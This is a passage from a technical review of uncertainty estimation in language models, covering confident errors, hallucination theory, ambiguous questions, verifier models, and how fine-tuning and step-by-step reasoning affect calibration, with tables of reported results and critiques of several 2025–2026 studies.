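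The results fit this explanation. On maths, the correction raised the PRR of the average by 0.09 and that of mean token entropy by 0.08, but didn't improve the sum. With Gemma 2 9B, mean token entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.40 and matched the best sampling method, although it needs only one answer. In translation, where longer outputs aren't much worse, the sum's mean gain was 0.09 or more. It gained most on datasets where it had been very weak, such as Finnish to English with Llama 3.1 8B, where it rose from 0.19 to 0.47. The average already scored 0.52 there and didn't change. For summaries, the gains were 0.03 or less.

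Vashurin and colleagues treat translation quality as independent of length and say that most of its trends are not statistically significant. But 45 of the 72 trends they report have a p-value below 0.05. The slopes are usually small compared with that of the sum, but similar to those of the average. The researchers also acknowledge that a straight line may be too simple for dialogue or multi-step reasoning.

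The version for maths and summaries also depends on the grader. The second line describes how graded quality changes with length, so if the grader gives long answers unfairly low marks, the correction builds that bias into the uncertainty score. The bias would then make the score look better in tests that use the same grader. Applying the correction with ROUGE-L F1 would recreate the problem that Santilli and colleagues describe, so it is safer to fit the line to human labels or to marks from a judge that people have checked.

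## Why are some false answers confident and some correct answers uncertain?

An uncertainty score measures how concentrated the model's probability is, not whether its answer is true. The score is low for a false answer when the model puts nearly all its probability on that answer, and high for a correct answer when the model divides its probability among several acceptable ones.

### How a false answer gets a high probability

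Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the first stage of training, which adjusts the network to minimise the average negative log-probability of the next token in a huge collection of documents. Suppose that 90% of the sentences about Australia's capital wrongly name Sydney and 10% name Canberra. If the model gives Sydney a probability of $q$, its average loss on these sentences is

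$$-0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.9$. The best possible predictor of this text would therefore answer "Sydney" with a probability of 0.90. It would be well calibrated to the documents but not to the facts, and more training on the same documents wouldn't help.

A pattern that usually holds can also make a model confident in a false answer. A country's largest city is often its capital, so a model that has read little about Australia might favour Sydney over Canberra for that reason alone. Its token probabilities would look the same as if it had read that Sydney was the capital.

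### Errors that the model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what they call self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats with the same meaning every time. For each question, they generated one greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if an NLI model judged all 16 answers equivalent.

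The temperature affects how many errors meet this definition. If answers are one word long and "Sydney" has a probability of 0.90, all 15 samples would be "Sydney" 83% of the time at temperature 0.5, but only 21% of the time at temperature 1. Some of these errors would therefore vary at a higher temperature.

Nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters were tested on TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. They made about as many repeated errors as the smaller models, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their total.

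To test error detection, Tan and colleagues built two sets of answers for each model and dataset. In one set, all the wrong answers were errors the model repeated, and in the other, they were all errors that varied. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct ones. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, then the mean over both datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The trained classifier takes the model's internal states as input.

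| Method | Llama, varying errors | Llama, repeated errors | Mean, varying errors | Mean, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Trained classifier | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.909 | 0.807 |

On repeated errors, semantic entropy drops from one of the best methods to slightly worse than chance, largely because of how it is defined. When all the samples fall in one group, the entropy is at or near its minimum, so a repeated error can at best tie with a correct answer. If 92% of correct answers also form a single group, the AUROC is 0.46, because each tie counts as half.

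The drops in the other rows are more informative because the researchers didn't use those scores to select the errors. On average, token probability is not far above chance. The classifier does much better, but it needs labelled answers and white-box access.

SelfCheckGPT was not part of this study, but the result should extend to it, because it also treats agreement between samples as a sign of truth.

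Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that most uncertainty methods are a kind of clustering, which measures how tightly a model's answers or beliefs group together without checking them against anything outside the model. They also show that the methods differ in which questions they rate as most uncertain. For science questions answered by Qwen2.5 32B, they compared the tenth that semantic entropy rated most uncertain with the tenth that EigV rated most uncertain. The reported overlap means that the two sets shared about 24% of their questions, compared with 10% expected by chance.

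Chen and colleagues are right that these scores measure agreement, but agreement can still be useful evidence of truth. When errors vary, semantic entropy has a mean AUROC of 0.882 in the table. Chen and colleagues don't count three kinds of method as clustering: token-level entropy and perplexity, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on answers labelled as correct or incorrect.

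### Errors about facts the model knows

Confident errors also occur on facts that a model can recall. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They treated a fact as known if the model gave the reference answer in all six attempts, one greedy and five sampled. They then asked the question again after a different opening prompt, such as a request for accurate answers. The models now gave wrong answers for between about 4% and 14% of the known facts, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. For example, Llama first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox after a prompt that asked it to be truthful.

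Simhi and colleagues then measured how certain the models were when they made these errors, using the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones. Between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations on known facts were on the "certain" side of the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

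These percentages are shares of only the errors on known facts. On Natural Questions, Mistral gave wrong answers for about 9% of known facts, and about 40% of those errors had a high first-token probability, so roughly 4% of known facts led to a confident error. On TriviaQA, roughly 1% did.

Any imperfect score leaves some errors on the wrong side of a threshold, so the percentages alone don't show that confident errors are a distinct group. Comparing prompts gives better evidence. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from two styles of prompt overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. The same questions tend to produce confident errors under different prompts, so chance doesn't fully explain these errors.

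*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found a similar range of 10% to 40% using other prompts, including one written in the voice of a child. It also found that the larger Gemma 2 27B was at least as certain of its errors as the 9B version.

It is debatable whether a model knows a fact if a new prompt can change its answer. *HACK* tested this by adding a vector to the model's internal states to move them towards those typical of correct answers. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on supposedly known facts, but only 5–7% of the errors on facts the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports the paper's distinction between the two kinds of error, although most errors on supposedly known facts remained.

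### When the right answer has high probability but another token wins

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability a model assigned to the correct answer when it gave a wrong one. They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the correct answer. If the total was at least 0.2, they called the wrong answer a commitment failure.

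In one example, the correct answer is St Basil's Cathedral, which can start with several different tokens. "Saint" has a probability of 0.244, "C" has 0.131 and "St" has 0.115, and together with other forms they total 0.501. But greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, which is "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, with a probability of 0.312.

Across nine models fine-tuned to follow instructions, the share of errors that were commitment failures rose with model size, from 16% to 41% in the Qwen family and from 16% to 47% in the Llama family. The paper's subtitle claims that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer".

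This claim is too strong for about 80% of the cases, where the model's first token matched the correct answer but the rest did not. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model favoured Smith. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and focus on the cases where the first token was wrong. Those cases make up only 6.0% of the errors of the largest Qwen model and 10.2% of those of the largest Llama model.

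The rising share also doesn't mean that larger models are worse at using what they know. From 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, Llama's errors on the 3,000 questions fell from 2,559 to 1,659. Its commitment failures rose from 401 to 780, but its correct answers rose from 441 to 1,341. If we assume that nearly all the correct answers also had a probability of at least 0.2 at the first token, the failure rate among questions where the right answer was available fell from about 48% to 37%. For Qwen, it fell from about 65% to 42%.

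Many of these errors are also less confident than those in *HACK*. When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose with model size from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama and from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen, but it stayed near 0.30 in the versions without instruction tuning. A probability of 0.49 is still low enough to flag with a token score. Errors are harder to detect when a name starts correctly and then goes wrong, such as George Washington Carver instead of George Washington. In the largest models, the entropy after "George" would typically be only 0.05 to 0.10, which indicates almost no uncertainty about the next token.

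### A statistical explanation of hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. They connect generating text with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task if we treat a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the model makes many mistakes at this task, it must also generate many errors:

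$$\text{error rate} \geq 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how poorly calibrated the model is at the threshold. The misclassification rate is measured on a test with equal shares of valid and false statements, so guessing gives 50%. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 false ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is very small. If a well-calibrated model can't tell true birthdays from false ones at all, the bound on its error rate is close to 100%.

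For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the result roughly predicts that a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate will be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument uses the Good–Turing idea from the section on sampling, which uses items seen once to estimate how many are still unseen.

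An uncertainty score should easily detect this kind of error. A calibrated model that has no information about someone's birthday would spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, so any date it wrote would have a negative log-probability of about 5.9. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times. It gave three different wrong dates, although they told it to answer only if it knew.

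Errors with other causes may vary much less. When the researchers asked the same model how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. With only two answers, the semantic entropy can't be above 0.69, even though every sample is wrong. The researchers attribute this error mainly to a poor model of the task, since language models process tokens and not letters. A later DeepSeek model that spells the word out gets it right.

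The theory assumes the training text is correct, so it doesn't cover falsehoods repeated in that text. Kalai and colleagues mention such falsehoods as a further cause of errors but don't analyse them formally. We therefore can't use their result to argue either that uncertainty scores should catch most hallucinations or that they can't.

Benchmark scoring also helps explain why models guess instead of admitting doubt. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting doubt. This affects the wording of an answer more than its probability. A model can state a specific date without any sign of doubt while giving that date a very low probability, and a token score can then detect uncertainty that the wording doesn't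 show.

### Does a second model help?

Different models often make different confident errors. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Simhi and colleagues also found little overlap between two models' errors on facts that both could otherwise state correctly. The overlap scores were between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 means identical sets of errors.

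To use this, Tan and colleagues give the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier. A small classifier trained on the verifier's internal states produces an error score $s_V$, which they combine with the score $s_M$ from a similar classifier on the original model:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that works best on a separate set of labelled answers. Averaged over the same eight tests as before, the verifier raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.807 to 0.864. When the classifiers were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it rose from 0.749 to 0.828.

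Some of the gain comes from the verifier's greater knowledge rather than from its being a different model. The table shows the AUROC of four verifiers on repeated errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ. The classifier on the original model scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Weight on verifier | Verifier alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
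| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Switching from a small verifier to a large one helps more than switching to a different model family. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the original model's classifier gets no weight. The 9.6% figure may also reflect model size, since Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large as the model whose errors it avoided. A less capable second model might share more of those errors.

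A large verifier alone does nearly as well as the combination, and it needs only the text of the answer. A user with black-box access to a commercial model could therefore check its answers with an open model, given enough labelled answers to train the classifier. This is less likely to work for misconceptions that are common in public text, because both models may have learned them.

### When several answers are correct

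A stricter threshold would catch more confident errors, but it would also reject more correct answers, including many that look uncertain only because the question has several good answers. Suppose a question has $N$ equally good answers and the model divides all its probability evenly among them. Each answer has a probability of $1/N$, so its negative log-probability is

$$-\log \frac{1}{N} = \log N$$

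If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert and the model is equally likely to name any of 20 suitable species, each correct answer gets an uncertainty score of $\log 20$, or about 3.0. The false answer "Sydney", with a probability of 0.35 as the capital of Australia, gets 1.05. Semantic entropy has the same problem. Because "camel" and "scorpion" have different meanings, the entropy over the 20 species is also $\log 20$.

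More generally, suppose the model gives the good answers a total probability of $q$, still divided evenly. The score of each is then

$$-\log \frac{q}{N} = \log N - \log q$$

Only the second term concerns the risk of error. A model with a 90% chance of giving a good answer, split equally between two such answers, scores 0.80 for either one. A model with a 50% chance of giving the only correct answer scores 0.69 for it, so the more reliable model looks less certain.

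Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this affects error detection. They built 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer, one has several, such as a question asking for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and one lacks the context needed to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked or rewrote them.

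The researchers tested 16 methods on four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and on GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 as the judge. For the ambiguous questions, the only response that counted as correct was a request for clarification. The table shows PRR averaged over the five models:

| Method | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
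|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed negative log-probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

The average PRR of all 16 methods was lower on questions with several correct answers than on questions with one. The PRR of mean token entropy fell by about a third, from 0.593 to 0.405. The models were about equally accurate on both kinds of question, and their answers had similar lengths, so neither difficulty nor length is likely to explain the fall.

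Some results differ from the averages. When questions had several correct answers, 4 of the 16 methods did slightly better for Llama 3.1 8B, and 7 did for Qwen 2.5 14B. Stated confidence remained competitive with other methods for GPT-4.1, but its performance fell sharply for Llama 3.3 70B. In a smaller test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, methods that need only the model's text again did worse when questions had several answers or lacked context.

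### When the question is ambiguous

When a prompt was unclear, the models usually chose one reading and answered it, although the John Smith example from the first section suggests that an unclear prompt should flatten the distribution and raise the score. If a user asks when "the war" ended, a model might assume they mean the Second World War and give "1945" a probability of 0.95. The negative log-probability is then only 0.05, and nearly every sample will be "1945", even if the user meant another war.

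Goloburda and colleagues found that uncertainty scores tended to be lower for ambiguous questions than for wrong answers to clear questions. As a result, adding ambiguous questions to those with a single answer reduced the PRR of mean token entropy from 0.593 to 0.445. Part of this drop depends on the grading rule, which counted nearly all answers to ambiguous questions as wrong because the models almost never asked for clarification. Even answers that happened to match what a user would have meant were counted as wrong.

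Having several valid answers makes a correct answer look uncertain, while an ambiguous question can make an unjustified answer look certain. Moving the uncertainty threshold can reduce one problem only by making the other worse.

### Why the distribution alone can't settle it

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a theoretical account of why these scores work when there is one correct answer and become unreliable when there are several. They compare the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with a true distribution, $p^*$, and split the total uncertainty in two:

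$$\text{total uncertainty} = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the data uncertainty. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

If only one answer is correct, the true distribution has zero entropy, and the model's error is the negative log-probability it gives to that answer. So high entropy must mean a large error. In the Canberra example, the most probable city has a probability of 0.40, so the error is at least 0.916 whichever city is right.

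Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small error, because the model may give a wrong answer a high probability. But a model whose average error is low can't do this often. Suppose a model's average error is 0.3 nats, and on 70% of questions it gives its top answer a probability of at least 0.95. When that answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most 0.05, so the error on that question is at least 3.0 nats. Such errors can make up at most 0.3/3.0, or 10%, of all questions, which is about 14% of the confident answers. This bound explains how entropy can work well overall despite some confident errors, but it guarantees very little on topics where the model's average error is high.

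Both arguments fail when a question can have several correct answers. Whatever distribution the model gives over $K$ answers, its error is zero if the true distribution is identical. If the only correct answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, that probability is at most $1/K$, so the error is at least $\log K$. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no score calculated from it alone can distinguish the two.

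To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed true distributions for real questions. They estimated them from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. For the essential components of the fire triangle, the counts were 32 for fuel, 31 for heat and 25 for oxygen, giving probabilities of 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29. They did this for 468 questions from a dataset called MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They then measured how often a score ranks two questions in the right order of model error, which reads like an AUROC. The table gives the range over six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters:

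| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

These results measure something different from those of Goloburda and colleagues, which look much better. In Tomov and colleagues' test, a good model has to reproduce the whole distribution of answers. When the question asks for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they estimate a probability of 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that gives Elsa a probability of 0.99 and Anna 0.01 is always right, but its error is 0.89. A model that gives the only correct answer to another question a probability of 0.41 has about the same error. It is also unclear why a good model should name the princesses in the same proportions as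 Wikipedia does. For a user who wants one correct answer, the fall of about a third in PRR is more relevant than the near-chance results.

### Using ambiguity to predict errors

The theory rules out separating the two kinds of uncertainty from the model's distribution alone, but a detector can use other information. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a small network to estimate $\hat{a}$, the probability that a question is ambiguous. They then combined two error predictors, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones:

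$$\text{predicted error} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_{\text{clear}} + \hat{a}\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

A simpler version uses one error predictor and adjusts its score by an amount proportional to $\hat{a}$. In one example, a model answers the question of how many levels Pac-Man has, which could mean all 256 levels or the 21 before the difficulty stops increasing. Semantic entropy alone led to a predicted error of 73.8% for an acceptable answer, and the adjustment reduced that error to nearly zero.

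The table shows PRR for Qwen3 14B. The third column is for the better of the two versions with estimated ambiguity, and the fourth is for the better of the two with ambiguity labels from the dataset.

| Dataset and input | No ambiguity information | Estimated ambiguity | Ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
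| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.761 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.813 | 0.788 |

Ambiguity information improves the prediction in every row. Surprisingly, the estimates often help more than the labels, although the network is not very good at recognising ambiguity, with an AUROC for this model of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that the estimates help more because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label.

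Another possible explanation is that the ambiguity network's output also contains information about errors that is unrelated to ambiguity. The researchers say the network uses several uncertainty scores and features of the sampled answers, so combining its output with semantic entropy may add much more than information about ambiguity. This would fit the much smaller gains when the error predictor already has all six scores. In that case, the ambiguity labels themselves add only 0.001 on TriviaQA, though a language model wrote those labels and some may be wrong. They add 0.020 on AmbigQA, where people labelled the questions.

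The researchers also chose the network's settings using the same questions they report results on, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high. The method needs questions labelled for ambiguity and answers labelled for correctness, and it has been tested only on English questions that the models answered from memory.

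## Do fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning change what the probabilities mean?

Most people use models that developers have trained further after pretraining to follow instructions, to write answers that human raters prefer, or to solve problems whose answers a program can check. Many newer models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Both the further training and the reasoning affect what a token score measures.

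### Why pretraining favours calibration

A base model is one that has had only pretraining. Suppose it answers a set of questions that each have two possible answers. It gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.70, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, so the model is poorly calibrated. Its average loss is

$$-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 = 0.696$$

The model could reduce its loss to 0.673 by lowering the probability to 0.60, without learning any new facts. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, which is plausible but unproven. Kalai and colleagues also expect calibration error to be small after pretraining.

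The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. It should be able to do this when asked for the capital of France, whether it goes on to write "Paris" or "It's Paris". This is much harder for a maths problem that takes ten steps to solve. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when base models answer directly, but doesn't predict this when they reason first.

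Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. They measured confidence as the share of samples in the largest group, so the results are about agreement between samples, not the log-probability of a single answer. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, including those with under a billion parameters.

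Base models that reasoned through the maths problems were underconfident. On school maths (GSM8K), the most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples gave a different answer.

### What rewards change

Reward training has a different optimum. Suppose the model's preferred answer has a 60% chance of being right, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. If the model gives that answer with probability $q$, its average reward is

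$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The model should always give the same answer, although it will be wrong 40% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this kind of training can indeed put most of a model's probability on a single output.

Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting probabilities, which prevents complete certainty. With the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises, where $r$ is the answer's average reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the preferred answer's probability rises to 0.92, so a model that started out calibrated becomes overconfident.

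GPT-4 is the usual early example of how fine-tuning can affect calibration. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average score on multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it, although some single exam scores changed much more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

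It is less clear which stage of training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one that then had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning on examples harmed calibration significantly and that RLHF then added little further harm. The two results may be compatible, because the loss favours calibration only on text like the training examples. The 2023 paper also found that synthetic examples with an unrepresentative distribution did more harm.

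Training usually rewards reasoning models when a program finds their final answer correct. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that this makes models overconfident in wrong answers, and that the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. They trained the two separately, which kept accuracy at the level of the standard method. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that accuracy and calibration improved together on maths and code when training gave more weight to answers whose reported confidence was far from the outcome. So a model can be both accurate and well calibrated, but rewarding correctness alone doesn't achieve this. Training a model to report a calibrated confidence also doesn't ensure that its token probabilities are calibrated.

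### Token probabilities against stated confidence

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared three single-answer measures of uncertainty on 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics. The researchers asked each model to write a short analysis, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to hedge its wording when unsure. The three measures were the length-normalised token score of the response, the stated confidence, and the amount of hedging, which another model, Llama 4 Maverick, turned into a number.

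The table shows how further training changed calibration error (ECE) and AUROC in six Qwen3 models. The base model's value comes before each arrow. Lower ECE is better, and higher AUROC is better.

| Model size | Token score, ECE | Token score, AUROC | Stated number, ECE | Stated number, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.546 → 0.579 | 0.575 → 0.570 | 0.711 → 0.663 | 0.501 → 0.526 |
| 1.7B | 0.435 → 0.539 | 0.560 → 0.616 | 0.539 → 0.499 | 0.538 → 0.584 |
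| 4B | 0.324 → 0.418 | 0.573 → 0.654 | 0.403 → 0.370 | 0.643 → 0.691 |
| 8B | 0.310 → 0.363 | 0.565 → 0.572 | 0.359 → 0.320 | 0.660 → 0.712 |
| 14B | 0.270 → 0.292 | 0.595 → 0.700 | 0.335 → 0.266 | 0.624 → 0.704 |
| 30B | 0.253 → 0.269 | 0.558 → 0.733 | 0.324 → 0.264 | 0.637 → 0.733 |

Tao and colleagues write that further training improved both calibration and ranking for all three measures. But in their own figures, the calibration of token probabilities got worse in all six models. Ranking improved in five of them, sometimes by a lot. A user who only wants to send the most doubtful answers to a human reviewer may therefore be better off with the further-trained model, despite its worse calibration. The stated number improved in both calibration and ranking.

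The token score here is length-normalised, so the easy words in the explanation keep it high even when the answer letter is close to a guess. The base models can therefore have errors of 0.25 to 0.55 without contradicting the claim that base models are well calibrated. Tao and colleagues also dropped responses that broke the required format, about 17% on average, so the two versions of a model were not always graded on the same questions.

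GPT-4.1 shows the opposite pattern to the Qwen models. Its token score had the lowest calibration error of the three measures (0.074, against 0.176 for the stated number and 0.166 for hedging) but the weakest ranking (0.684, against 0.748 for the other two).

Hedging had the best averages over all 80 models, and Tao and colleagues recommend it as a practical tool. Some of its success probably has little to do with the model's own doubt. The judge tended to rate responses that ignored the instructions as highly uncertain, and these were often wrong. This helps explain how Qwen3 0.6B, which was right only 25% of the time, got an AUROC of 0.763. The judge was also given the question and would answer 79% of this test correctly itself, so it may have recognised some wrong answers even though it was told to consider only the wording.

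Qwen3 models can also reason at length before answering. Turning this on raised the token score's AUROC in all eight models tested, by between 0.057 and 0.213. Calibration improved too. For the 14B model, ECE fell from 0.292 to 0.090 while accuracy rose from 63% to 83%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.92 in both modes, and ECE fell because accuracy moved closer to that level.

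### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the next word

When a model reasons before answering, an average of token probabilities or entropies over the whole text mostly reflects the reasoning. Many of the reasoning tokens are uncertain because of choices that have little to do with whether the answer is right, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore", or whether to check a step or move on.

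*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined where entropy was highest as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. The most common words at those points were ones like "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check", rather than mathematical terms. The researchers then cut the reasoning off at such points and made the model answer from what remained. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%, a difference of one problem. The model had usually settled on an answer well before it stopped writing, and much of the later entropy therefore reflected uncertainty about whether to keep checking.

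Scoring only the final answer has a different problem, because its probability depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 42 in 60% of attempts and to 36 in the other 40%. Once the text says "so the total is 42", the model gives 42 a probability of 0.99 as the final answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is a sum over all the possible reasoning texts $r$:

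$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$$

For 42 this is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. A token score on the final answer gives 0.99 because it is conditioned on a single reasoning text. Estimating the 0.60 requires several complete attempts.

Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, compared mean entropy over the full response with mean entropy over the answer alone. They tested three models that reason about images (Qwen3-VL 2B, Qwen3-VL 8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash) on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks, which gave nine combinations of model and benchmark. Full-response entropy was significantly higher for wrong answers in all nine. Answer-only entropy was unreliable because it was higher for wrong answers in some combinations and lower in others. Full-response entropy separated right from wrong answers more strongly in eight of the nine.

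Full-response entropy is therefore the better choice of the two here, even though it mixes several kinds of uncertainty. A likely reason is that harder problems make the model more uncertain during its reasoning, while the final answer has high probability whether the problem is hard or easy. Full-response entropy would then mainly measure how difficult the problem was for the model, and it would miss errors in low-entropy reasoning. In one pair of nearly identical questions about maps, GLM's entropy-based confidence was 87.2% for its wrong answer and 90.2% for its right one.

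### Does calibration get worse as reasoning continues?

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, split Qwen2.5 7B's reasoning on 300 GSM8K problems into steps and converted each step's average log-probability into a confidence score. The calibration error, which measures the gap between these scores and how often the final answer was correct, rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Zhao concludes that token confidence becomes less reliable as the reasoning goes on.

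This conclusion doesn't really follow from the numbers. The confidence came from the formula

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar{\ell} + 1.5)}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability. Since $\bar{\ell}$ can't be above 0, the confidence can't be above 0.818, and at the first step it was between 0.802 and 0.818 for every problem. The calibration error is then little more than the gap between 0.81 and the accuracy. Accuracy was 63% over all 300 problems, which gives the 0.186. An error of 0.312 implies an accuracy of about 50% among the problems that reached an eighth step, of which there were only 42 by one count in the paper and 25 by another. Problems that need more steps are probably harder, so the increase could appear even if nothing about the probabilities changed during the reasoning.

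The starting value also depends on the formula. A different formula, applied to the same log-probabilities, gives 0.133 or 0.265 at the first step. In Zhao's larger run on all 1,319 test problems, the same model was right about 90% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.81 would be too low instead of too high.

### Which entropy falls?

Zhao's main experiment measures something else. After each step, the model finished the solution five times at a temperature of 0.7, and Zhao computed the entropy of the five final answers. The table compares solutions in which this entropy never rose by more than 0.01 with those in which it rose at least once:

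| Model and problems | Share with no rise | Accuracy, no rise | Accuracy, at least one rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 300 from GSM8K | 74% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all of GSM8K | 68% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 27% | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 300 from GSM8K | 40% | 72.3% | 37.6% |

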